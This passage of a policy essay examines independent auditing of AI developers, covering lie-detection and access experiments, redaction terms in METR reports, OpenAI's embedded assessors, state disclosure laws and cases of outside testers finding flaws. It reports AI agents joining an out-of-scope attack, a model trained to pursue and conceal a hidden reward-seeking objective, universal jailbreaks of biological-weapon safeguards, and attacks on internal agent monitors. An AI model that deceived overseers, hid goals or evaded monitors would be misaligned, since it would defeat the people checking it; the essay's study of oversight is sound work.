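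In the swapping task, the dishonest developer replaced the classifier's response with its response to a similar input that the classifier had put in the opposite category with about the same confidence. Goyal and colleagues scored the auditors on how well they separated honest responses from swapped ones, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Auditors that saw only the final prediction scored about 0.5, however many queries they made. Access to the classifier's raw score raised the average score by 0.08, access to the hidden layer nearest the output by a further 0.06, and access to the one nearest the input by another 0.05. Even with full access, the average was only about 0.7. More queries helped up to about 100 per model, and a larger auditing network rarely helped.

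The lie detectors were scored on the same scale. Giving auditors access to one hidden layer, the one nearest the output, raised the score by 0.13 on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. With 3,000 transcripts but no hidden layers, the auditors scored 0.90, but they scored 0.92 when they had one hidden layer and only 100 transcripts. With one layer and 3,000 transcripts, they scored 0.98. Scores also differed between models, and with only the text of the reply, the auditors scored 0.91 on Google's Gemma but 0.78 on Mistral.

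More queries can replace deeper access when the auditor only needs a more precise estimate of something the outputs already show, but not when an honest developer and a dishonest one could return the same outputs, as in the swapping task. Lie detection falls between these cases: extra transcripts made up for the missing layers in Mistral but fell slightly short on average across the four models.

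The high scores for lie detection were for lies that the models told under instruction, the kind on which Goyal and colleagues had trained the auditors. With full access and the most data, the auditors averaged 0.99 on that kind but only 0.67 on kinds they hadn't seen before. On one of these unfamiliar kinds, where a model under pressure chose a different answer from its usual one, they did no better than chance for two models. Extra transcripts tended to make performance on unfamiliar lies slightly worse, perhaps because the auditors were learning the quirks of their training examples.

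The small classifiers took five numbers as input and had three hidden layers, so their exact scores are weak evidence about frontier models. The reasoning behind the fairness result should still hold, since estimating an average takes a lot of data regardless of model size. I would be more careful about applying the swapping result to frontier models.

A chatbot's developer could hardly submit the answer to a different question without anyone noticing. It would be more likely to cheat by substituting a better-behaved model, but the experiment didn't test that kind of cheating. Attestation addresses it more directly by showing which program produced the answer.

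The lie-detection task did use real language models, but the largest had about a tenth as many parameters as GLM-5.1. A real auditor would also lack thousands of transcripts already labelled as honest or dishonest. A 2025 experiment by Marks and colleagues also supports deeper access, since seeing the weights and training data helped auditors find a planted objective.

When a model's internal activity helps an audit, the auditor doesn't need to take a copy of it. A lie detector could run beside the model inside an enclave, read the one hidden layer it needs and release only a score.

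## Redaction and the auditor's right to publish

Even if a developer gives an auditor extensive access, the public may see little of what the auditor finds. The 2026 contracts that METR has described gave developers the right to redact information from a report before publication. How much readers can rely on the published report depends partly on what the auditor is allowed to tell them about the redactions.

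### Four arrangements and what readers can infer

Under the strictest terms, the developer can block the report altogether. METR's earliest work was done under terms close to these. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* describes the tests of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude as informal pilots under confidentiality agreements, in which METR had no right to disclose its findings outside the companies.

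When developers can veto publication, published audit results look better than audit results overall. Suppose auditors examine 100 systems and find serious problems in 50, and developers block 40 of those 50 reports. Of the 60 published reports, ten describe a serious problem, so the failure rate appears to be one in six when it is actually one in two. Readers who knew that all 100 audits took place would at least be suspicious about the missing 40. Auditors therefore need the right to announce an audit when it begins, even if they can't promise to publish the result.

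A veto does less harm if the developer doesn't use it and the auditor can disclose that it existed. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) state in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have blocked their review or cut any part of it. Anthropic cut nothing, and METR made minor changes after hearing Anthropic's comments but kept all its conclusions. METR agreed to the review before Anthropic announced its new access terms, and expects different terms in future.

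Other contracts let the developer strike out passages but not stop publication. If the auditor can't mention the cuts, the report can mislead readers even when every remaining sentence is true. For example, an auditor might write that a monitoring system caught 95% of planted attacks but didn't cover a tenth of the company's servers. If the developer removes the part about the servers as a confidential detail of its infrastructure, the remaining text is accurate but far too reassuring. Readers can still learn from the problems such a report describes, but they can't take the lack of a reported problem as evidence that there isn't one.

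METR now begins a report with a short redaction summary statement, where it tells readers whether the company removed anything important to METR's conclusions. If the statement is unqualified, METR believes the text mentions every important omission. In a qualified statement, METR warns readers that they can't see some of the reasoning. This resembles a qualified opinion in financial auditing, except that METR has seen the evidence missing from the report.

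An auditor's statement about redactions covers only what the developer struck out, not what it left out of the report from the start. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, a review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR found no specific redactions that Anthropic had asked it to comment on. But the risk report relied substantially on non-public evidence that it only summarised, including internal tests of AI research ability and a survey of how staff used the models. METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out.

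Readers can be more confident in a redacted report if an official also receives the full text, because someone with legal powers could then catch a developer hiding a bad result behind a claim of confidentiality. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code for complying with the AI Act, works roughly like this. Developers that sign it send the Commission's AI Office detailed reports on their most capable models and may publish only summaries. The safeguard does little, though, if the official doesn't read the full text or can't act on an unjustified redaction.

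### Three METR engagements under different terms

Three assessments that METR published in 2026 show how much these terms matter. *Frontier Risk Report* covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* covered the attack on Hugging Face. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

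| | Four-company pilot | OpenAI and Hugging Face | Research at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Each company's most capable internal models, with raw chains of thought, and non-public information about their use and monitoring | Six days on site; about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files | Eleven weeks; internal data on training, computing power and benchmarks; about fifteen interviews |
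| Scope | Whether AI agents inside the companies could start running without permission in February and March 2026 | Seven agreed questions, mostly about 7 to 13 July | How much AI was accelerating AI research |
| Payment | None | None, but about $400,000 of free API credits | None, but free use of models |
| Redactions | Each company could remove or anonymise non-public information about itself | OpenAI could remove any non-public information except the broad scope and terms | Anthropic could remove any non-public information, and removed most of the evidence METR found most informative |
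| Limits admitted | Companies could leave silently; METR seldom contested redactions | Incomplete records; heavy reliance on unreliable AI agents for analysis; concern about deterring future invitations | Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations |

The four-company pilot gave developers less control than some earlier arrangements had. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company approved the non-public information that METR could disclose. METR then wrote the public report, which the companies had no right to approve. It sent them a draft a week before publication and made minor edits in response to their comments.

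Any company could leave silently, for any reason, before it had approved the disclosure of its information, so readers can't know whether another company joined, disliked what METR found and left. This doesn't weaken the results for the four companies in the report, which all stayed. Readers would also struggle to compare the four, because METR tried not to invite obvious comparisons of their capabilities or safety.

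According to the pilot's redaction summary statement, there were no important cuts beyond those noted in the text. But METR acknowledges that companies removed several interesting details that supported its main claims. METR noted a redaction only when it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. A report can therefore carry an unqualified statement even when some of the supporting evidence has been removed.

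METR had planned to spend only two days on site at OpenAI, but the company invited the team back twice, first to clarify how staff had put the datasets together and then to provide a fuller set of transcripts after METR pointed out gaps. METR thinks this greatly strengthened the report. However, the agreed scope left out earlier incidents during training, a later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, and the company's investigation and planned repairs. As a result, readers can learn very little about how well OpenAI responded, even though the report covers the agents' behavior in detail.

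METR's private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 excerpts from the agents' raw chains of thought. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, citing intellectual property. METR paraphrased some of the others, using curly brackets to show where its words replaced the model's. METR was sometimes unsure what the original meant, and the exact wording can matter, for example in judging whether an agent understood that an attack was out of bounds.

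OpenAI also gave feedback beyond redactions, and in response METR made corrections and edited the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. A change of emphasis removes no information, so a redaction summary statement wouldn't cover it, but it can change what a busy reader remembers. METR's footnote about these edits is therefore useful, though a list of the main ones would have been better.

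The assessment at Anthropic examined commercial secrets in the most depth and had the most material cut before publication. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's account of what it saw, which included forecasts for a future model and the computing power used in each area of training. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the secret, but METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

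The redactions hid less about METR's main estimate than their scale suggests. METR put the speed-up at a factor of about two but, Bot Mutiny reports, would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3. The published analysis of benchmark scores gave a similar range, from 1.1 to 2.9, depending on the method. The redactions probably matter more for judging whether the acceleration will continue. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic removed the analysis of possible bottlenecks, although he summarizes one of the report's central conclusions as being that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

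Mowshowitz thinks METR is implying that the redacted material makes a stronger case. He may be right, but METR also wrote that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine the evidence. It would be a mistake to assume that all the redacted material supports the same conclusion.

### METR's October principles

METR could disclose so much about the redactions at Anthropic because of the principles for working with AI companies that it published on 14 October 2026. In them, METR calls for the right to tell readers whether a company used its redaction rights and whether any finding depended significantly on the missing information. METR applied the same terms to its review of the research section of Anthropic's August risk report.

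These rights mainly stop a developer from making a heavily redacted report look complete. They can't prevent heavy redaction, but they give the developer some reason to redact less, because a developer that wants to quote an auditor's reassuring conclusion would rather not have a notice about missing evidence above it.

In addition to these principles, METR has rules about money. It is funded mainly by donations and has not accepted funding from AI companies. It also refuses donations from employees of leading AI companies, or made at their direction. METR aims to disclose any conflict of interest that it can't remove. The credits METR used at OpenAI were not income, but the team relied heavily on AI agents to review more than a thousand very long transcripts. A company that stopped providing credits and high usage limits could make such an investigation much slower without formally refusing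 anything.

### Why companies redact and why auditors hold back

Anthropic described its redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This reason is commercial, but it also concerns public safety if faster AI development is dangerous. It is hard to assess because a company that cared only about its lead might remove the same figures as one that cared only about slowing a dangerous race. Anthropic presents its evaluators as the solution, because they can see what the company won't publish and share reasoned conclusions about it.

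OpenAI's stated reason was intellectual property, which it interpreted broadly. It removed figures on transcript length and part of the name one agent had given itself, which METR replaced with "[big]". The limit on raw reasoning has a plausible commercial purpose, since a rival can train a model to imitate another model's reasoning. But 30 or even 100 short excerpts would be of little use as training data, so the limit looks stricter than necessary unless the wording itself reveals something about how OpenAI trains its models.

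These cuts are some evidence for premise 1, that fear of losing secrets is a main reason developers resist audits. OpenAI removed technical details but allowed METR's account of about 700 agents joining an attack that many of them recognised as outside their task. If OpenAI had mainly feared embarrassment, it would have had more reason to remove that account. This evidence is limited because OpenAI had already discussed the incident in public, and a company hiding a surprising failure might behave differently.

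Concern about embarrassing a developer can also shape a report before the developer redacts anything. METR admitted that it had chosen to leave some unflattering claims out of the four-company report, apart from anything the companies cut. In the OpenAI report, METR explained that its team knew a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders to investigate serious incidents, and that this affected its judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction.

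METR says in both reports that it stands by its conclusions. There is no particular reason to doubt this, and an auditor can't tell the public anything if companies stop inviting it. But that assurance covers only what METR published, and the pressure partly affected what it left out. Readers should probably treat a voluntary audit as a minimum account of the problems. METR wants clearer standards for what companies should disclose to assessors and the public. These would help because an auditor can contest a redaction more easily by citing a rule than by risking the company's goodwill.

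Cotra, who worked on the OpenAI investigation but was writing in a personal capacity, argues that readers should not have to rely on an auditor's judgement where possible. They will generally have to trust that the auditor isn't lying about what it saw, but in her view it should publish enough of the evidence for other scientists to interpret it themselves. Publishing it would also show which auditors are competent and which are too friendly to their clients. She thinks a careful reader of the Hugging Face report can interpret the incident about as well as she can, though METR didn't publish its prompts or code.

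Cotra says public documents are the main way companies learn about each other's safety work, because sharing details privately with a competitor is legally and socially difficult. This conflicts with Anthropic's reason for redacting, which is to keep competitors from learning from its evidence. Each position makes sense for different material. A description of how to monitor agents would mostly help a rival be safer, so a developer should need a good reason to withhold it. Withholding is easier to justify for data on which uses of AI speed up research, since that would mostly help a rival move faster. METR's assessment at Anthropic was about exactly that, so it was always likely to be hard to publish.

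Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions but accepts them if the report could not have been published without them. He also supports journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and thinks lawmakers should want to see the full report. A subpoena would let officials examine the evidence without giving it to competitors, as long as Congress kept it confidential.

### OpenAI's terms for embedded assessors

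OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, sets out a new arrangement involving four organisations: Apollo Research; METR; Transluce, which studies the behaviour of AI systems; and Goodfire, which studies their internal workings. The protocols cover the scope of the work, a secure on-site environment, disputes, conversations with employees, conflicts of interest and publication.

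The four have different tasks. Apollo Research will test the claims that training did not reward models for subverting human control, that strong tests don't bring out such behaviour, that models haven't attempted it in internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal any attempt. METR will look for misbehaviour, setting its own priorities, in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week on-site review of how well OpenAI's own tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the intended task.

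Goodfire's main audience will be OpenAI's own researchers, although it also plans to publish what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work, and cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying the company for more than $5 billion. OpenAI may benefit greatly from Goodfire's help, but the public shouldn't count that help as oversight in the same sense as the other three projects.

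Apollo Research has described its publication terms in the most detail. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but may not request a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo Research can explain how the cuts affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them. This is better than only stating whether anything important to the auditor's conclusions is missing, because an auditor might be entirely confident in a finding while admitting that nobody else can check it.

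The ban on removing findings merely because they are unfavourable will matter less than it seems to, because almost everything an auditor learns about an unreleased model is confidential, and OpenAI can usually cite that as its reason for removing a damaging passage. The ban would be stronger if OpenAI had to show what a competitor or an attacker could do with the information.

The restriction on conversations is more unusual. Apollo Research can't publish information from discussions with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or the assessors establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo Research can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

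This rule is defensible because an engineer may misremember, or describe one team's practice as the whole company's, and because a formal confirmation makes the company answerable for the claim. But the rule also gives the company some control over what interviews can add to the documents. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitor was switched off for a week. If the relevant logs are outside the agreed scope, Apollo Research would have to ask OpenAI to confirm this. The request might reveal who had mentioned it, and employees who realise this may say less.

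Apollo Research calls explaining the conditions and limits of its work "meta-transparency", and considers its right to do so an essential part of the deal. It will publish two reports, one on what the training rewards and another on testing, internal use and whether subversion would be detectable. Both will list questions the team couldn't assess. If they do this candidly, readers will be able to judge the arrangement by its results.

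Critics have focused on access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the programme much more restrictive than the "employee level" access Altman had said he would grant. OpenAI gives assessors some of the resources its researchers use, such as source code and training data, depending on what each evaluation needs. An assessor with access to one training run may have to ask for permission to investigate a suspicion in a related project, which an employee could do without asking.

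Mowshowitz reports that former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions unacceptable. He credits OpenAI for acting voluntarily. But he points out that the company presented the programme as fulfilling the White House accord and did not mention Altman's stronger pledge of 12 September. He takes this as a sign that OpenAI may be retreating from that pledge. The programme is a pilot, so OpenAI could still widen access later.

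OpenAI gives assessors narrower access but grants fairly specific publication rights, at least to Apollo Research, whereas METR had broad access at Anthropic but could publish little of the best evidence. This difference alone is not enough to rank the two companies, because OpenAI's assessors have yet to publish and the subjects differ. It does suggest that "employee-level access" is an incomplete measure of openness, since a developer takes less risk in showing an auditor more if it controls what the auditor can disclose.

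### What state laws let developers withhold

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report on new models, including how far outside evaluators were involved. A developer may redact what is necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe the nature of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the unredacted information for five years.

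New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act allows redactions on largely the same grounds. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, and the legislature then amended it to follow California's law more closely. It is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, so developers have not yet published anything under it.

Both laws deal with the developer's own documents. They don't give a private auditor the right to publish anything, and a developer can still demand broader redaction rights in an audit contract than the law would allow for the developer's own report. A public description of outside evaluators' involvement would at least make it harder for a developer to hide that an audit took place.

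*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as its lead writer, explains the thinking behind SB 53. The law relies on developers to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies gain powers to verify their claims. Redactions depend heavily on trust in developers. SB 53 has no special procedure for challenging a redaction, although California's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a violation and could presumably argue that a redaction was unnecessary. The five-year rule would preserve the original text for such a case.

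Officials receive somewhat more information than the public about models that companies use internally. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, notes that the California and New York laws and the EU's code all address such use. It gives the example of Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which was available inside the company for at least six weeks before the public announcement. Under SB 53, large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, and the state exempts these summaries from public-records requests. Because the office receives only a summary, it could miss whatever the developer chose to leave out.

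### Hattingh's proposals

Hattingh examined draft bills from California, New York, Michigan and Illinois in September 2025 and found that they gave too much weight to trade secrets. One danger is that a developer redacts a genuine secret that readers need. For example, a company might invent an efficient safety test that competitors could copy once they knew its basic idea. The company could then lawfully redact the whole description, and nobody outside the company could tell whether the test was any good.

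The other danger is that companies will claim too much as a trade secret. Courts often decide whether something qualifies only after a lawsuit, and until then a company can treat any arguable claim as certain, perhaps to protect its reputation. The drafts in New York, Michigan and Illinois let the state's attorney general request the unredacted document. They did not require anyone to request it, and they did not explain what the state could do after reading it.

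The Michigan and Illinois drafts also required an annual review by an outside auditor, which would have covered compliance with the redaction rules. Hattingh doubts that this would settle ambiguous claims. Deciding them takes evidence and legal argument, and an auditor the developer chose for a much broader task may have neither the interest nor the expertise to do this.

The main proposal is a public-interest exception. A developer could not use trade secrecy to withhold information that the public needs to be reasonably informed about catastrophic risks or the developer's methods of managing them. It could still redact trade secrets that the public does not need for this purpose, and it could withhold essential information on other grounds, such as national security. The law could also list material, such as model weights, that is always exempt from disclosure.

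Hattingh would add a way to contest redactions:

1. The developer sends its redactions and its reasons to the attorney general.
2. The attorney general checks them against the legal standard.
3. If the attorney general objects, the developer can defend the redaction or suggest another way to tell the public what it needs to know.
4. The developer publishes the revised document.

A state could make the review optional or compulsory, decide how much the developer has to prove, and have an independent body conduct it. Other industries have precedents. Federal rules on hazardous chemicals and several states' rules on fracking make companies justify their claims to secrecy, and members of the public can petition for a review of the chemical claims. Pennsylvania can require disclosure of some information about storage tanks to protect health, safety or the environment, even if it is a trade secret.

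Hattingh considers the exception more important than the procedure because it would shape what developers can reasonably expect. After *Monsanto*, those expectations affect whether a later disclosure law takes their property. But the exception would change little in the meantime if nobody enforced it. The developer would decide whether its own secret was essential to the public, and Hattingh accepts that the exception might make no meaningful difference to redactions without some way to challenge that decision.

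Enforcing it would also be difficult. An attorney general's office would need people who understand AI training, and a year-long dispute could last longer than the model stays in use. Hattingh's proposals also leave developers considerable freedom over what to include, so developers might respond by writing vaguer documents that have fewer redactions but no more information.

The redactions at Anthropic show another problem. SB 53 would not have governed METR's report, but suppose a similar law with Hattingh's exception did. Evidence about how fast AI is speeding up AI research seems necessary for understanding catastrophic risk, so Anthropic could not withhold it merely as a trade secret. It could instead argue that publishing it would endanger public safety by helping other developers go faster, which is close to the reason it gave METR. The exception rightly allows this argument, because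 it may be correct, but an official would have to read the redacted evidence to find out.

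## Whether outside auditors find flaws that developers missed

Premise 3 is that auditors with access to sensitive material find flaws the developer missed. Outsiders have found new flaws in AI systems, and developers have fixed some of them within days. It is much harder to tell whether the developer's own staff would have found the same flaws with a little more time or money.

### Why a second team finds different flaws

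Developers tend to test a safeguard against the attacks they had in mind when they designed it. A second team starts from other assumptions and uses other methods, so it can find new flaws even if its members are no more skilled. It may also have expertise that the developer lacks. An AI company with hundreds of excellent machine-learning engineers may have few people who know how intelligence services break into computers. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) credits government testers with deep expertise in cybersecurity, intelligence analysis and threat modelling (working out who might attack a system and how).

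An auditor also has no stake in the release. An engineer who notices odd behaviour a week before a launch may sincerely conclude that it is unimportant, because calling it a problem would hold up everyone else's work. An auditor isn't under that pressure, although one that hopes to be invited back still has some reason to please the developer.

Insiders also have the advantage of knowing the system, and they can keep looking for flaws for as long as the company pays them. An auditor spends much of a short engagement learning how the system works and rediscovering problems that the staff already know about. The number of flaws an auditor reports therefore reveals little about what the developer missed until someone compares the auditor's list with the developer's.

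### Estimating how many flaws both teams missed

Software engineers have used capture-recapture, a method biologists use to estimate the number of fish in a lake, to estimate the number of bugs. Biologists catch some fish, mark them, put them back and see what share of a second catch has marks.

In an invented example, a developer's staff find 40 flaws in a model. Auditors who haven't seen the staff's list find 15 flaws, and 9 of them are on it. The staff had therefore found 9 of the auditors' 15, or 60%. If those 15 are a fair sample of all the flaws, the staff found about 60% of the total, which must be roughly

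40 × 15 ÷ 9 ≈ 67.

The developer found 40 flaws and the auditors found 15, nine of which the developer had also found. Together they found 46 different flaws, which leaves about 21 of the estimated 67 undiscovered. The audit has added six flaws to the developer's list and given the developer some reason to think that its own tests catch only three flaws in five.

The estimate is imprecise when the overlap is small. Six flaws in common would have given a total of 100, and twelve would have given 50. A more serious problem arises when both teams look in the same places. Suppose the model really has 250 flaws, of which 20 are obvious and 230 obscure, and the teams find the following numbers on average:

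| Invented case | Flaws in the model | Found by staff | Found by auditors | Found by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious flaws | 20 | 17 | 10 | 8.5 |
| Obscure flaws | 230 | 23 | 5 | 0.5 |
| All flaws | 250 | 40 | 15 | 9 |

The totals match those in the first example, so the formula again gives 67, but 204 flaws remain unseen instead of 21. Both teams are good at finding the obvious flaws, which makes the overlap large and suggests that few flaws are left. The formula would also fail if both teams tested only the public chatbot and not the systems the company uses internally.

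If the auditors deliberately avoid what the staff have already tested, the estimate will be too high. With only two flaws in common, it would be 300. Looking somewhere new is often the best use of auditors, but a developer that hires them for this can't also use their findings to estimate how many flaws remain.

Outsiders can seldom make even a rough estimate for a real model, because they don't know which flaws the developer's staff had already found. An auditor could make one if the developer shared its internal list of flaws after the auditor had finished its own tests.

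### What the US and UK government institutes found in 2025

Some of the best-documented findings come from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). On 12 September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic both published accounts of their work with these government bodies.

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how CAISI tested ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on a user's behalf. CAISI found two new security flaws that could, in certain circumstances, have let a skilled attacker take over a user's session. CAISI's team at first thought the product's other protections made the flaws useless to attackers. The team then got past those protections by combining the flaws with an attack on the AI model itself, a method that worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business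 day of hearing about them.

Expertise mattered in this case because the attack required knowledge of both conventional software security and AI. A team that knew only one of them might well have dismissed the flaws as harmless. It is less clear how much confidential access helped. CAISI had early access to the product, which helped it understand the design, but it carried out the attacks on the released version. A very good team without that access might have managed the same thing more slowly with an ordinary subscription.

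UK AISI's work for OpenAI depended more on access. From May 2025 it looked for ways around the safeguards against using ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 to develop biological weapons. OpenAI provided prototypes of the safeguards, versions of its models with some protections removed, its internal policy on biological misuse, and the chain of thought of the models that monitor conversations. It also switched off some protections during testing, including the system that bans suspicious accounts, so the testers could examine one part at a time.

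Teams from UK AISI and OpenAI met about once a week. UK AISI attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and UK AISI attacked it again. Over the summer this produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. OpenAI responded to some by changing the product, to others by correcting how it enforced its policies, and to others by retraining the classifiers that flag dangerous content. Some of the flaws were errors in how OpenAI had configured the product, which let harmful material through without any check.

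UK AISI looked especially for universal jailbreaks, single methods that defeat the safeguards across many harmful requests. By the end, it needed sophisticated techniques to find one that evaded the whole system, and developing it triggered so many warnings that a real attacker would probably have lost their account before finishing. OpenAI says that UK AISI considered the safeguards substantially stronger than when testing began.

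Deep access can also inflate the number of findings. OpenAI acknowledges that some of the failures would have been much harder for malicious users to reach, because they can't read the monitor's reasoning or turn off account bans. These flaws are still worth fixing, since an attacker may eventually find another route to them, but some may not offer a practical way to get help with a weapon.

Anthropic gave both institutes early versions of its Constitutional Classifiers, which are designed to detect attempts to get dangerous information out of its models. The institutes tested safeguards for systems including Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and found weaknesses both before and after release. Several of their attacks disguised harmful requests so that the classifiers missed them. Anthropic could address some of these by improving detection. But one universal jailbreak exposed a weakness in the basic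 design, so Anthropic restructured its safeguards instead of just blocking that attack.

Anthropic also explains how access helped. Government testers could develop an attack against an unprotected model and then adapt it to progressively stronger defences. They saw the classifiers' scores while they worked and could tell whether a failed attempt had come close. They also had documents about the safeguards' design and known weaknesses, so they didn't have to search blindly. This is plausible, but Anthropic didn't run the same tests with a second team that lacked those advantages, so it's unclear how many findings came from the extra access.

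NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI, also attributes "concrete security improvements" to CAISI's work. Both NIST and UK AISI refer readers to the companies' own posts for details. The companies and institutes all benefit when their collaboration looks productive, so these statements are not quite independent confirmation. But the posts describe specific failures that the companies had no need to reveal.

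### The exchange of tests between OpenAI and Anthropic

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their internal safety tests on each other's public models and published the results. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, while Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Each company relaxed some of the safeguards around its own models to avoid interrupting the tests.

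OpenAI found that the Claude models were good at following a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them, but resisted jailbreaks less well than o3 and o4-mini. In a test of factual accuracy, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions, while OpenAI's reasoning models answered more often and made more mistakes. Anthropic's tests found more worrying behaviour. According to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025), none of the models appeared seriously misaligned and o3 was the most robust. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing to cooperate with misuse, including by giving detailed instructions for making drugs.

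OpenAI already knew about much of this. It wrote that the areas for improvement Anthropic identified generally matched its existing research priorities, and that it had seen similar strengths in its reasoning models. It may have learned more from Anthropic's tests of situations that its own tests emphasised less, such as conversations about spirituality and opportunities to report wrongdoing. OpenAI also reported that GPT-5, which it had released by the time the results came out, did better on sycophancy and misuse. These improvements can't all be credited to the exchange, since OpenAI was already working on both problems.

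A second team's tests can also have flaws. In one jailbreak test, the Claude models seemed to do worse than o3 until OpenAI accounted for errors by the program that graded the answers. In another test, OpenAI took prompts that people had developed by attacking particular models and ran them unchanged on other models. A model can do well on such a test because the attacks were made for a different model. The developer of the tested model is often in the best position to notice such flaws, so auditors should show it their findings before publishing.

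The exchange differed from an external audit in two ways that matter for premise 3. Each tester was a competitor, so its stake in the results was the opposite of an insider's. Because the companies tested public models, neither had to reveal its weights, training data or internal records. The exchange is evidence that different tests are useful, but it provides little evidence about what an auditor gains from seeing trade secrets.

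### The search for a hidden objective

Marks and colleagues came closer to testing the value of access in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They gave a model an undesirable aim and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it.

The hidden aim was to get high scores from reward models, the programs that rate a model's answers during training. The researchers first trained the model on invented documents describing 52 biases that reward models supposedly had, such as a preference for recipes containing chocolate, even where it made no sense. They then trained the model to exploit most of those biases. It also exploited the few they had left out of this training, which suggested that it had learned a general aim rather than a list of tricks. The researchers also trained it not to reveal that aim when asked.

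Four teams had three days to find a model's hidden objective. Three of them could examine the model's weights and training data, and all three found it. Their methods included searching the training data, studying the model's internal activity and prompting the model in ways that exposed the objective. The fourth team could only send the model questions and read its answers, and it did not find the objective.

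Four teams are a very small sample, and the unsuccessful one lacked both the weights and the training data, so the result can't show which mattered more. The training data may have been unusually helpful, because the researchers had planted the aim using documents that described the biases, and a team that found those documents had found much of the answer. An accidental flaw will rarely have such a clear explanation in the training data.

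The teams also knew there was something to find. A real auditor may be examining a model with no hidden objective, and has to decide when to stop looking.

Even with these weaknesses, the experiment is good evidence that some flaws are very hard to find from the outside. It doesn't show that auditors find more than insiders, because a developer's own staff already have the access that the successful teams needed. Supporting premise 3 also requires the evidence from the government institutes, where a second team found things the first had missed.

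### Later tests of monitoring and of written arguments

In 2026, METR examined the systems and arguments that developers rely on when they use their own models. In March, it reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and had found several new vulnerabilities. In October, it reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had spent three weeks attacking the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents for misbehaviour. They also found several new vulnerabilities.

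Customers never use these monitoring systems, so outsiders couldn't have tested them without the company's permission. The October result therefore meets both conditions in premise 3: the flaws were new, and finding them required access that the public lacks. The work took only two people and three weeks.

Auditors can also find flaws in a developer's reasoning. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little catastrophic risk from its models automating research. METR concluded in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the report didn't adequately support this claim, which relied partly on a survey of 16 staff members. The criticism meant that Anthropic had less reason for confidence than its report implied, not that its models were dangerous.

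METR (2026) published both its original review and an updated one, and expected Anthropic to revise the public report along the lines the updated review anticipated. Correcting a written argument takes far less work than redesigning a safeguard, but it matters if the company uses that argument to decide what is safe to release.

How much an auditor can check depends on what it reads. Jurkovic and colleagues based their review of another section of Anthropic's August risk report solely on the company's internal version of the report, and described the review as relatively lightweight. Reviewers in that position can spot a missing step in the argument, but they can't verify a claim such as that a monitor covers every agent.

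### METR's review of the August risk report

METR's review of the research section of the August report drew on much more evidence and found a different kind of flaw in the public summary, which understated what the private evidence suggested. Anthropic had told the public that the speed-up from AI was still below a factor of two, but its private central estimate was only just below two.

The number two mattered because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a doubling of the pace of progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that the company meets the threshold when it observes or expects progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much to the work. The acceleration must also plausibly come from AI automating research, rather than from something else such as more computing power.

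Anthropic had some grounds for its public wording, "less than two". According to Brinsa, the private report described the central estimate as more likely too high than too low. METR suggested that "roughly two" would still have been more informative, and that seems right. When an estimate is this close to a threshold, readers need to know how uncertain it is more than whether the best guess is above or below the threshold.

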